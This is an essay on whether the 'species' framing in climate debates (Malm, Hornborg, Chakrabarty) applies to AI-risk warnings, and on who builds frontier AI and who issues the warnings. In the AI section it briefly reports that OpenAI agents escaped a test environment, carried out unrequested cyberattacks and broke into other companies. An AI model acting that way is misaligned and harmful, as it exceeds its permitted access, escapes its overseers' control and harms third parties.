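# Concentrated agency in AI risk compared with diffuse agency in climate change

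## What is the fossil-capital objection to speaking of humanity as one agent?

Scientists, journalists and politicians often say that humanity has changed the climate. This is a species framing, which describes a danger as something humanity as a whole causes, suffers or must solve. In 2014 Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg, human ecologists at Lund University in Sweden, criticized that framing. They argued that a small class of owners, rather than humanity as a whole, caused climate change by building an economy that runs on coal, oil and gas, and that the harm falls unequally. Their argument is the fossil-capital objection, named after Malm's term "fossil capital".

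Warnings about artificial intelligence also use a species framing. They say that AI could endanger humanity, while a few firms build the systems in question. Whether the fossil-capital objection applies more or less strongly to these warnings depends on what Malm and Hornborg were objecting to, which can be found in their dispute with the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty.

### The Anthropocene and the human species

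The dispute grew out of a proposal in geology, which Chakrabarty (2009), in *The Climate of History*, traces to a short statement published in 2000 by the chemist Paul Crutzen and the marine scientist Eugene Stoermer. The current epoch is usually called the Holocene, the warm period of the past ten to twelve thousand years. Crutzen and Stoermer thought that humans now affect the land and the atmosphere so heavily that it needs a new name, the Anthropocene. In 2002 Crutzen put its start in the late eighteenth century, when air trapped in polar ice begins to show rising carbon dioxide and methane, and noted that James Watt designed his steam engine in 1784. Other scientists prefer other dates, from the beginnings of farming to the surge in consumption after 1950. Oldfield, Barnosky, Dearing and colleagues (2014), in the editorial that launched the journal *The Anthropocene Review*, held that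 the idea is useful whether or not geologists formally adopt it, because the physical and biological changes are real.

Chakrabarty, a historian at the University of Chicago, came to the subject from the left. He wrote that twenty-five years of reading Marxist analyses of capital and postcolonial criticism had not prepared him for global warming. His essay defends four theses. The first is that human-made climate change ends the old separation between human history and natural history. Historians had kept the two apart because people can understand what people have made, whereas nature, in the philosopher R. G. Collingwood's phrase, has no "inside" for a historian to think himself into. But people have lately become a geological force, able to alter the planet's basic physical processes, so historians can no longer tell one story without the other. The second thesis concerns freedom. Historians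 usually present the period since 1750 as a long struggle for rights and self-rule. In those same centuries people switched from wood to coal, then to oil and gas, and Chakrabarty observes that most of the freedoms they won have required a lot of energy to enjoy.

The dispute began with his third thesis, that historians must join the history of capital to the history of the human species. He anticipated the objection, asking why the poor, whose carbon footprint is small, should be included in a word like "mankind" when the blame belongs to the rich nations and to the richer classes of the poorer ones. He accepts the facts behind this objection, including that capitalist industry produced the crisis, and he thinks critics of capitalism still have work to do. But he thinks their critique is not sufficient, for two reasons.

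Chakrabarty gives two reasons for not treating climate change purely as a crisis of capitalist management. The first is that the changed climate may last much longer than capitalism, or persist after capitalism has turned into something else, so treating it that way would misjudge its size. The second, which matters more to him, is that warming has exposed conditions of human life that no economic system created and none can do without. Farming, for example, depends on a climate that people did not create. About ten thousand years ago the ice age ended, for reasons to do with the Earth's orbit and tilt, and temperatures settled into a range in which grasses such as barley and wheat could grow. Chakrabarty calls such things parametric, or boundary, conditions, and he says they are "independent of capitalism or socialism". Socialist and capitalist states both disturb them by burning coal, and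 he sees no difference in principle between the two in their use of fossil fuel. He uses the word "species" to name the kind of creature that depends on those conditions. The planet itself will survive any amount of warming, so the crisis makes sense as a crisis only for forms of life, including human life.

Chakrabarty makes two concessions in the essay. First, he denies that anything in human nature led to the Anthropocene. "We have stumbled into it," he writes, and he cites the historian Kenneth Pomeranz on how much chance was involved in the shift from wood to coal. Second, he accepts the diplomats' formula of "common but differentiated responsibility", under which all countries share the duty to cut emissions and those that have emitted more owe more. He says that one may blame the West for what it has done or China for what it is about to do, and that both arguments belong to the history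 of capitalism and modernisation.

The fourth thesis limits the other three. People can feel that they belong to a class or a nation, but they cannot experience being a species, because a species is a concept and "one never experiences being a concept". Humanity therefore cannot become conscious of itself and act in the way Marxists once expected of the working class. People can, however, share a sense of catastrophe. Chakrabarty provisionally calls the collective that forms around it "negative universal history": a "we" that arises from a common danger, claims no common identity and leaves the differences among its members in place. He likens the mood to the old fear of nuclear war, but thinks it very important that a nuclear war would have been a conscious decision by the powers of the day, whereas nobody intended climate change.

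His wording is not always as careful as his concessions. In the same passage he says that climate change shows the effects of "our actions as a species". This makes the species the one who acted, which is a stronger claim than saying that it is in danger or depends on a stable climate. Malm and Hornborg's objection has some basis here.

### Five claims against the species

*The geology of mankind?* (Malm and Hornborg, 2014) argues first against the natural scientists and then against Chakrabarty. It makes at least five separate claims, any of which could be true even if the others were false.

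Malm and Hornborg first object to tracing the Anthropocene to early humans' control of fire, as several scientists do. Michael Raupach and Josep Canadell called learning to control fire the "essential evolutionary trigger", and Crutzen, Will Steffen and John McNeill made a similar argument. Malm and Hornborg reply that fire was a trivial necessary condition for stoking a boiler, as were language, tools and co-operation. People had all of these for many thousands of years without building an economy on coal, so none of them can explain why one emerged in one country in the nineteenth century. Malm and Hornborg borrow a comparison from the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who said that one might as well explain the success of Japanese fighter pilots by the evolution of binocular vision and opposable thumbs.

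Malm and Hornborg attribute the turn to fossil fuels to the owners of the means of production, not to the human species. Only a person who owned a mill, a mine or a ship could install a steam engine in it, and such people were a tiny minority even in Britain. Their reasons for investing came from their position, which let them profit from cheap land in a depopulated New World, slave labour on that land, British workers in the factories and mines, and a world market for inexpensive cotton cloth. Malm and Hornborg make the same point about later technologies. Electricity, the internal combustion engine and aviation also arrived through investment decisions, sometimes with help from governments, and emissions remain very unequal today.

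Their claim about consent is separate from the claim about owners, although the paper does not distinguish them. A small group can act for a large one if it has a mandate, as a government does, but nobody gave the mill owners one. According to the paper, the species never voted for steam and never exercised "any sort of shared authority" over its own fate or that of the Earth. So even a reader who accepts that a nation went to war when its cabinet did has no grounds for saying that humanity switched to coal.

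Malm and Hornborg claim that the harm is also unequal, disputing Chakrabarty's statement that the rich have no lifeboats in this crisis. They contrast the effects of Hurricane Katrina in the black and white neighbourhoods of New Orleans, of Hurricane Sandy in Haiti and Manhattan, and of rising seas in Bangladesh and the Netherlands.

Malm and Hornborg's last claim is that species talk makes people passive. They argue that climate scientists moved climate change from nature into history by discovering that people, not the sun or volcanoes, are warming the planet. The same scientists, or their colleagues, then moved it back into nature by explaining the human part with an inborn trait. Malm and Hornborg would rather call warming "sociogenic", the product of particular social relations that arose at a particular time and could end. They fear that a person who blames a trait acquired in the Stone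 Age cannot imagine dismantling the fossil economy and has nobody to oppose. One objection is that it hardly matters to other living things which humans burned the coal. They agree, and say the Anthropocene may be a useful idea for polar bears, but polar bears can't stop the damage, and humans who want to act need to know which humans to confront. They do not accuse the scientists of bad faith, and call the idea an ideology "more by default than by design". However, they support their claim about passivity with reasoning rather than evidence, and Crutzen and Stoermer drew a call to action from the same idea.

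Malm and Hornborg regard population growth as the best counter-argument, because if it drove emissions, the species would be responsible after all. They report that carbon dioxide emissions grew by a factor of 654.8 between 1820 and 2010 while population grew by a factor of 6.6, so emissions per head rose about a hundredfold. They also cite David Satterthwaite, who compared countries from 1980 to 2005 and found that population tended to grow fastest where emissions grew slowest. They conclude from this that population growth cannot be a cause at all. That conclusion is too strong, because poor countries had both high birth rates and little money for fuel, and each extra person could still have added some emissions. The hundredfold rise per head is the better argument, because it shows that population growth alone falls far short of explaining the increase in emissions.

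Four of the five claims are about the cause of the danger, and one is about its victims. The arguments about fire, owners and consent are meant to show that a small group, not the species, brought the danger about. The argument about turning the social back into the natural belongs with them because it concerns how people explain the causes. Only the argument about hurricanes and sea walls is meant to show that the harm falls unequally, and so that the species is not one victim either. Malm and Hornborg nonetheless give both halves the same standing, writing that the species is as much an abstraction "at the end of the line as at ...". That may well be right for the climate, but the two halves are logically independent, so someone could accept what they say about the source and reject what they say about the end of the line.

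### Why the cotton mills changed from water to steam

The causal part of the objection rests mostly on the claim about owners, on which Malm had done original research. In *The Origins of Fossil Capital*, Malm (2013) asks why British cotton manufacturers gave up water wheels for steam engines. People in Britain had burned coal for heat, on and off, since the Romans, but a hearth needs only so much coal, so household use could grow no faster than the number of households. Malm uses the term "fossil economy" for an economy whose growth depends on burning ever more fossil fuel. Such an economy could develop only after someone used coal to turn a wheel and so drive machines, a use for which demand has no such limit. In 1784 Watt patented a steam engine that could do this, and Malm studied cotton because it was the first industry in which that engine became the main source of power.

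Historians have usually explained the shift to coal and steam by scarcity. E. A. Wrigley, the most influential of them, describes an economy that drew its materials and energy from the land, ran up against the fixed supply of land, and escaped by digging up coal. Richard Wilkinson adds population pressure, arguing that England had too many people, the good mill sites ran out, and steam made up the shortfall. Both explain a national change as one might explain the behaviour of a species, in which a population grows, meets a natural limit and finds a way round it without anyone in particular deciding anything. Malm objects that such historians write as if the fossil economy were "the work of humans in general".

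He then checks the story against the figures and finds that it fits them badly, starting with the dates. The Robinson brothers put the first steam engine of the new type into a cotton mill in 1786, but found the coal too expensive and went back to their river. In 1800 British cotton mills had 84 engines from Watt's firm and around a thousand water wheels. Steam caught up only between the mid-1820s and the late 1830s, some forty years after the patent. That delay is hard to explain if the mills were short of power.

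The rivers also had plenty of unused power. In 1983 Robert Gordon reconstructed the flow and fall of eleven rivers in the English textile districts and worked out how much of their potential the mills were using in 1838. The mills used 3.4 per cent on the Irwell, 1.7 per cent on the Derwent, 0.8 per cent on the Dove and 7.2 per cent on the Spodden, the most heavily used of the eleven. In the 1820s the biggest water mills had between 300 and 500 horsepower, while a steam engine of 60 horsepower was unusually large. Water wheels also broke down less often than steam engines and turned more smoothly, which improved the quality of the thread.

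Price does not seem to explain the switch to steam either, because water power was usually cheaper. A mill owner had to buy coal from a merchant but could use the river for free once he had paid his rent. Stanley Chapman estimated that in 1840 a unit of horsepower in a cotton mill cost £86 from steam and £59 from water. In 1849 the manager of Quarry Bank, the best-known water mill of Britain's largest cotton firm, calculated that replacing his wheel with a 100-horsepower engine would cost the firm an extra £274 a year. John Kanefsky, who compiled the standard statistics, found that water was cheaper in nearly all circumstances as late as 1870.

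Manufacturers switched from water to steam even though steam was more expensive and, at the time, no better. Malm argues that they did so to gain power over labour. Water power tied a mill to the riverbank. Malm's later book, *Fossil Capital*, argues that steam gave owners better control of their workers and let them concentrate production at the most profitable sites and the most convenient hours. Cassegard (2016), summarising the book, adds that the profitable sites were the big towns, and that steam spared owners the common rules and planning that shared rivers would have required. Planned large reservoirs would have made much greater use of Britain's rivers, but in Malm's account the manufacturers failed to unite behind the plans because they could not stand the co-operation involved.

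Malm's case against scarcity, strength and price as reasons for the move to coal is more secure than his case for labour control. The first draws on several earlier historians who had no stake in his theory, and on the accounts of a working mill. The second is his own, and a review on the LSE blogs called the book a "radical reinterpretation". Even if access to workers in towns counts as a cost consideration, broadly understood, and the owners were pursuing profit as usual, that would not make humanity the agent. The claim that owners made the choice requires only that water was plentiful and cheap, that no general need forced Britain into coal, and that mill owners chose their own engines. The figures do not settle whether another owner, or another country, would have made the same choice soon afterwards.

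Malm also calls global warming the unintended by-product "par excellence", and says that a Lancashire manufacturer who ordered a steam engine is most unlikely to have thought about Arctic ice or the monsoon. The cause-side claim is thus about who made the decisions, and does not require that anyone intended or even foresaw the harm.

### Chakrabarty's later answers

Chakrabarty has returned to the subject repeatedly since 2009 and has conceded most of what Malm and Hornborg say about the cause. Chakrabarty (2014), in *Climate and Capital*, writes that no one doubts that capitalist or industrial civilisation, living on cheap fossil energy, is the proximate cause of the crisis, and that a minority of nations is historically responsible for most emissions. He still thinks this leaves something out, and his main example is population. The governments of China and India justify new coal plants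 by the number of people they have to lift out of poverty, and neither country was pursuing unbridled capitalism while its population exploded. Population also affects other species. Animals used to survive changes of climate by moving, but now they find people living wherever they might go, as human refugees will too. Chakrabarty also cites the geologist P. K. Haff, who argues that without modern energy and communications the human population would fall from seven billion to about ten million. On this view, the poor belong to the history of a dominant species as much as the rich do. Chakrabarty supports the point with a thought experiment in which a more equal world burns the same fuel and the climate is worse.

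This does not disprove the hundredfold rise in emissions per head. Both sides can be right about the period they address. Malm and Hornborg were explaining the past two centuries, while Chakrabarty is also considering the next one, in which several billion people may reasonably want goods such as refrigerators.

Chakrabarty's other argument in 2014 answers the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, who had claimed that one part of life on Earth, the capitalist economy, now decides the fate of the whole, so people must deal with capitalism before they can deal with the climate. Chakrabarty replies that capitalism is caught up in processes far larger than itself. The carbon cycle will clear the excess carbon dioxide from the air over about a million years, with or without humans, and he proposes treating such processes as "coactors". He adds that nobody who studied only capital could have predicted global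 warming, because establishing it took 800,000-year-old ice cores and satellite measurements. That is true but proves little, because how people discovered a problem doesn't show who caused it. Treating the carbon cycle as a coactor also leaves Malm's question about who chose the engine unanswered, because a carbon cycle doesn't make choices.

Chakrabarty (2016), in *Whose Anthropocene?*, replies to Malm and Hornborg by name, chiefly on their claim that the rich will have lifeboats. He maintains that a bad enough crisis would reach the rich too. He claims less for the species than his critics suppose, saying that he never gave it a moral purpose in history and doubts that it can act as one rational agent. He defends viewing humans as a species on the scale of evolutionary time. He takes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari the story of an animal that stood in the middle of the food chain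 until about 100,000 years ago, then rose to the top too fast for other creatures to adapt. That rise is visible on an evolutionary scale, while the differences between rich and poor appear only at a finer resolution. He argues that people need to zoom in to see the suffering of many humans and zoom out to see the suffering of other species. Even if the rich did have lifeboats and were the only people left after some vast extinction, he says, their survival would still be the survival of the species.

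"The Geology of Mankind?" partly anticipates this reply by granting that the species view might be useful to polar bears. From far enough away only the species is visible, but people do not make policy from that distance. Chakrabarty himself names industrial civilisation as the cause when he looks more closely, so the dispute over the cause is now mostly about wording. He has a better case about what the danger threatens, because the conditions he describes hold for everybody, however unequally people feel changes in them. The species framing works better as a description of what is at stake than as an account of who caused it.

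### Two questions about AI

Malm, Hornborg and Chakrabarty were arguing about the climate, so any application of their arguments to AI is a reconstruction. A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its makers did not intend and would not endorse. A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains AI systems at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI would not fit neatly on either side of Chakrabarty's contrast between nuclear war and warming. Identifiable people at a frontier developer would have decided to build the system, as with the bomb, but none of them need have wanted the result, as with coal.

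The agency behind a danger is concentrated if a few identifiable actors make the decisions that produce it, and diffuse if the danger results from the combined acts of very many people, none of them decisive. Climate change has involved both, with a few mill owners at the start and billions of people burning fuel since. If "humanity" is still the wrong name for those who caused climate change, is it even less accurate for those who would cause an AI catastrophe, given how few frontier developers there are?

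The comparison may reverse when it comes to who is harmed. Malm and Hornborg could point to sea walls and neighbourhoods on higher ground as evidence that some people can protect themselves from climate change. If a misaligned AI became powerful enough to threaten people everywhere, even its makers might have nowhere to go, and it might then be accurate to call the whole species the victim.

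## Who is meant by "humanity" in warnings about AI, and who issues them?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to help prepare ways of slowing AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints it with comments from some of the signers. One signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that the world "is locked in a deadly race" and that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down".

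Gao gives humanity three roles in that short comment: it creates the danger, because the world is running the race; it is the victim, because everyone's survival is at stake; and it must respond by coordinating. These groups differ enormously in size, though the word "we" makes them sound like one. A handful of companies, including Gao's employer, and a few governments are racing, while nearly everyone else can only hope to survive.

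The cause-side claim, that a small group created the danger, contradicts only someone who says humanity created it. Someone who says that AI could kill everyone has not said who built it, and the relevant objection is the victim-side claim, that the harm falls unequally. A call for everyone to respond is a proposal about duties. It may be unfair, but a whole town sometimes has to fight a fire that one man lit. Malm and Hornborg's worry that talking about humanity as a species discourages action does concern the response.

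### Which warnings name the builders

A remark by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, fits the cause-side claim almost perfectly. In April 2023 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the downside of AI was that at some point "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing", though it was Google and a few rivals that were developing it. The publicity for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes a similar line, that "the world is racing to build something truly new".

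Few of the best-known warnings go that far, and some don't mention AI's makers at all. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, states that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. "Extinction" makes the whole species the victim and "global priority" makes the whole world the responder, but the statement doesn't mention who builds AI. Its two comparisons also differ in agency, since usually no one is responsible for a pandemic, while very few people would be responsible for a nuclear war.

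*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) has the same gap. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published it in January. He described AI as a turbulent and inevitable rite of passage that would show what humans are like "as a species". He wrote that people were "about to be handed almost unimaginable power" but did not say who would hand it over, although his own company was among the few that could. The metaphor of adolescence also makes a set of business decisions look like a stage of growth. Malm and Hornborg had made a very similar complaint about climate scientists who traced the fossil economy back to the control of fire.

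Malm and Hornborg's claim about causes does not strictly refute the extinction statement. They were answering people who said or implied that the human species as a whole caused climate change, whereas the extinction statement doesn't identify who is building AI. A milder complaint is that readers will assume everyone is responsible, or no one. How serious this is depends on what else readers can see, and in 2023 they could see the names of the people building the systems among the signatures below the statement.

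Other warnings identify the builders, at least by type. Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, write that if "any company or group" builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". By a superintelligence they mean an AI that outdoes every human at almost every mental task. They distinguish the roles more clearly than any other text here does. A company or group builds the AI, everyone dies, and the people they hope to rally are "key decision-makers and regular people". The word "any" leaves open which company would be responsible, because in their view it makes no difference which one gets there first.

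"Pacing the Frontier" also names the builders as a class. Its signers write that the leading AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that this could speed up development "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", where "our" covers everybody. They say nobody slows down because every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure", so the companies appear in the letter mainly as parties under pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) took the same view of their position. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, even though all would gain by stopping together. Whether that pressure excuses anyone depends on replaceability, the degree to which others would do what an actor does if that actor stopped.

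The people who say "we request" in the letter are a still narrower group. A copy of the signature list that akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July had 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Mowshowitz reproduces a slightly later count, in which the signers made up 9.8 per cent of the staff at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its laboratory DeepMind, based on staff totals estimated from LinkedIn. Most signers are engineers and researchers, who on Malm and Hornborg's account would hardly count as decision-makers, just as the spinners in a steam mill did not choose the engine. But Amodei also signed, as did several of Anthropic's other founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

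In September, Amodei (2026) used "we" to mean AI developers when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", since only people who build the models can improve them. He reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, and that similar but milder incidents happened at Anthropic and elsewhere. He also says that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make the risks worse. In a sequel dated November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling cosmic dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risks depends largely on what "the people who build it" choose to do and on how societies govern AI.

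That is close to Malm and Hornborg's case for calling warming "sociogenic". Amodei also traces the danger to what particular people do rather than to a trait of the species, though his politics are far from theirs and he assigns part of the responsibility to society. In ten months he went from writing about a humanity that is handed power to writing about builders who make choices. A writer can evidently adopt and drop the species framing, even when he runs one of the firms in question.

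In AI companies' mission statements, humanity is the beneficiary. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity. When it endorsed the July letter, it spoke of making sure that AI "benefits everyone". Google DeepMind describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. The cause-side claim does not apply here, because each company is speaking about itself and it is clear who makes the AI. Malm and Hornborg's claim about consent does apply, because a company that says it acts for humanity is claiming something like a mandate, which humanity has never given it. Some of the staff seem to see this difficulty. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI and signed the July letter, wrote that democratic processes should decide the pace of progress and that he, like his employer, did not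 want to leave that decision to individual laboratories.

### When the builders sign the warning

Malm and Hornborg acknowledged that the climate scholars they criticised rarely served any vested interest. Critics of AI warnings can't say this as easily about the people who issue them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of three frontier developers first among its notable signatories. They are Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei, and their companies kept developing AI after they signed. Microsoft executives also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

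The signatures make it hard to argue that the framing conceals who builds AI. But the press release, headlined "Top AI Scientists Warn", lists the three chief executives beside professors and Turing Award winners, as people who know about the danger. Readers learn that the executives are worried, and may not ask what they are doing about it at work.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres take a much harsher view. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper, they argue that the movement to build artificial general intelligence uses the language of safety and of benefiting humanity to evade accountability, while its products harm marginalised groups and centralise power. This is the closest argument in the AI debate to the fossil-capital objection. However, Gebru and Torres criticise both the claim that a company works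 for everyone's benefit and the separate claim that everyone is in danger. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone is in danger, but they want to stop the companies that claim to work for everyone's benefit.

Other critics accuse the companies of hype. They reason that a product able to end the world must be powerful, and therefore worth buying or investing in. On the day the extinction statement came out, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether it was a marketing ploy. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay "also reads as a positioning statement". By September 2026, critics had a more specific motive to suspect, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the ways people read Amodei's call to slow down.

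Dave Karpf, who has dissected the manifestos of technology executives for years, has a better argument, and it doesn't depend on anyone being insincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom. He then points out that Anthropic is winning the race. It had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was telling investors about a possible market of 30 trillion dollars. For Karpf the important word in "We Must Pace the Frontier" is the first one, since he doubts that the industry should police itself at all. Amodei's own text gives this some support. He writes that a coordinated plan would buy time for safety work without costing developers their "commercial advantage" or the United States its lead in AI. A slowdown on those terms leaves everyone in the place they already hold. (In fairness, he also wants governments to compel other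 companies to admit outside evaluators, so it isn't self-regulation all the way through.)

The Chinese reaction was similar, but about nations rather than firms. According to Alberto, Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run *Global Times* described it as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. In the climate debate, too, people from poorer countries have heard "humanity must cut back" as a request from those who got rich first.

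### How well the charge of hype holds up

Many of the worries are older than the companies. Yudkowsky has been writing about smarter-than-human AI for more than twenty years, longer than OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has existed, and has no AI product to sell. Amodei dates his work on the risks to 2016, "long before Anthropic was founded", though this is weaker evidence because he was already working in the field. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

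Altman's later statements are awkward for both sides. He talked about extinction less as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 he said that he didn't think everyone was going to die, and his September 2024 essay on the future of AI didn't mention extinction. If fear sold chatbots, he had more reason than ever to spread it. A sceptic can answer that fear helped a small laboratory attract money and staff, and that Altman dropped it when he had plenty of both. The dates are consistent with that explanation. But in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, he was alarmed again. "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", he told a podcast, to "give ourselves enough time for society to harden", as Axios reported. OpenAI also paused its own model training, which was a costly step if the aim was only publicity.

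If talk of extinction were good for business, as the hype theory holds, other technology leaders would probably promote it too, but several have dismissed it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought them overhyped in 2018. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that large AI models need and whose value rose roughly eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. Yet when a journalist told him in 2023 that he dreaded AI, Huang said that it was no different from how microwaves work.

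The warnings that AI builders signed differ in what they asked of the builders. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in the training of the most powerful models. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, an overview of such statements, names only one head of an AI company among its supporters, Elon Musk. Two months later, the heads of the three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement, which was far more frightening but asked for no restrictions. The 2026 letter was milder about the danger, with no mention of extinction, and only slightly more demanding. It asks the government to develop tools for a slowdown, which *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes as tools to use "if it ever becomes necessary".

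Nate Soares complained that the letter, which opens by saying that a good outcome "is not guaranteed", was "softpedaling". He said nobody would let engineers write that way about a bridge if experts were arguing over whether its chance of collapse was 2 per cent or 90. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and wise, because people who disagreed about how bad things were could all sign. Either way, the text that the most builders signed plays down the danger, which counts heavily against the charge of hype. It fits better with the more ordinary suspicion that people in these companies are sincerely worried and prefer warnings that commit them to little. The opposition of Google, OpenAI and Meta to an early Californian bill to impose safety rules on large models also fits that suspicion. Amodei has lately gone further by committing Anthropic to admit outside evaluators before any rival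 had to do the same.

None of this bears on whether the warnings are true. A builder may profit from a warning and still be right.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

The charge that extinction warnings distract from other AI problems is about the warnings' effects, so it can hold whatever the motives of the people issuing them. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, called the extinction scare a ghost story in June 2023 and said that people were using it to hijack attention from the problem regulation needs to solve. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, argued that putting hypothetical harms ahead of existing ones diverts money and lawmakers' time from the existing harms. In 2025 Brookings, the Washington think tank, published a milder version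 of the argument, advising policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks while still preparing for existential ones.

The complaint matters to the fossil-capital comparison because existing harms have visible culprits. When a firm's program discriminates against job applicants, people blame the firm rather than humanity. If talk of extinction draws attention away from such cases, it protects the firms whether or not anyone intends it to. But firms have made this complaint as well. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges", almost certainly without meaning to draw attention to Meta's misdeeds.

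Hardly anyone who made or denied the charge in 2023 offered evidence. One analysis, published online late that year, tried to test it with five kinds of data, starting with policy. President Biden's executive order on AI that October, the main piece of American AI policy since the scare began, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini herself called it comprehensive. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. At Britain's AI Safety Summit, however, three of the four round tables on risk were devoted to subjects connected with extinction.

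The analysis also used Google searches from the start of 2022 to estimate how interest in extinction risk affected interest in other topics, after allowing for interest in AI generally. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series usually varies) was associated with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Critics such as Whittaker and the linguist Emily Bender also gained Twitter followers faster during the scare than before it. Funding continued as well. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021, and ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

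The last kind of evidence was a parallel with environmentalism, where people who care about bird habitats or overfishing seldom complain that climate change takes attention from them. The analysis put little weight on this because almost everyone who worries about the damage warming does today also worries about the worse damage it may do later, so there is no separate camp to feel neglected, as there is in AI. This difference also affects any other comparison of the two debates.

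These results make a large distraction effect in 2023 unlikely, but they don't establish much more. The search model assumes that no hidden factor drives interest in several topics at once, which is surely false. It also implied that interest in extinction risk slightly reduced interest in Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on that subject, so effects of this size may be noise. Foundations take months to approve a grant, and some of those made in 2023 may reflect earlier plans. A critic can gain followers because journalists want a quotation against the doomsayers, while the bias she studies gets no more attention. The analysis covers less than a year, and its author works in AI governance and leans towards the people who worry about extinction.

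It also doesn't settle the question of blame, because a person could pay plenty of attention to biased software and still believe that humanity in general is building superintelligence. How people use the warnings is better evidence on that question. In September 2026 the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI issued a joint statement (New York State Assembly, 2026). They wrote that researchers who can't stop their models from going rogue put at risk the systems "that keep our society running", and they called on the laboratories to eliminate the risk of a catastrophe resulting from "their rush to build highly capable AI systems". These politicians already wanted rules, so their statement doesn't show how an ordinary reader takes such a warning, but it does show that a person can believe everyone is in danger and still name the laboratories as the cause.

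## How few build frontier AI, compared with those who produce fossil fuels?

People often say that a handful of companies are building frontier AI, and campaigners say much the same about oil and coal. One way to compare the two industries is to count how many of the largest companies in each it takes to reach half of the total. For fossil fuels, the total is the carbon dioxide that the fuel releases. There is no equivalent measure of the danger from AI, so the nearest substitute is AI compute, the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI systems.

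### Thirty-odd producers

In 2024, 32 companies accounted for just over half of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement, according to InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update*. InfluenceMap, a British think tank, maintains the Carbon Majors database, which the researcher Richard Heede first released in 2013. Its analysts calculate the carbon released by burning the coal, oil and gas each company produces in a year, then add the company's own emissions from flaring, leaks and operations. They exclude crude oil that a company buys to refine, so each barrel counts only toward the company that owned it when it was extracted.

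The number of companies responsible for half of fossil fuel carbon emissions is falling. It was 32 in 2024, down from 38 five years earlier, and it stayed above 40 from 2005 to 2013. Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* gives 36 for 2023. Some companies have merged, and the largest have also been raising their output. About two thirds of the producers in the top half of the ranking emitted more in 2024 than in 2023, compared with 28 per cent of those in the bottom half.

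The figure of 32 is less exact than it looks. Adding up the shares in InfluenceMap's ranking gives 30 producers with the Chinese cement industry, which the database records as a single producer, and 33 without it. A bigger uncertainty is how to separate producers owned by the same state. InfluenceMap's *The Carbon Majors Database* (2024) found that 57 producers accounted for 80 per cent of emissions from 2016 to 2022, but it treated China's coal industry as one producer. A later edition, InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors* (2025), split the coal output of China, Russia and four other countries into separate companies. In the figures for 2024, it takes all 166 active producers to reach 80 per cent. The number rose because InfluenceMap had drawn the boundaries between producers differently, not because the industry had broken up.

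If all the companies from one country count as one producer, then by a rough count from the same ranking, half of the world's emissions trace back to five or six countries: China, the United States, Russia, India, Saudi Arabia and perhaps Iran.

Many smaller firms also produce fossil fuels. *The 2024 Global Oil & Gas Exit List*, compiled by the German environmental group Urgewald and its partners, covers 1,769 companies that extract oil and gas, transport them or generate power. Together they account for 95 per cent of the world's oil and gas production. Coal mining is outside the list's scope.

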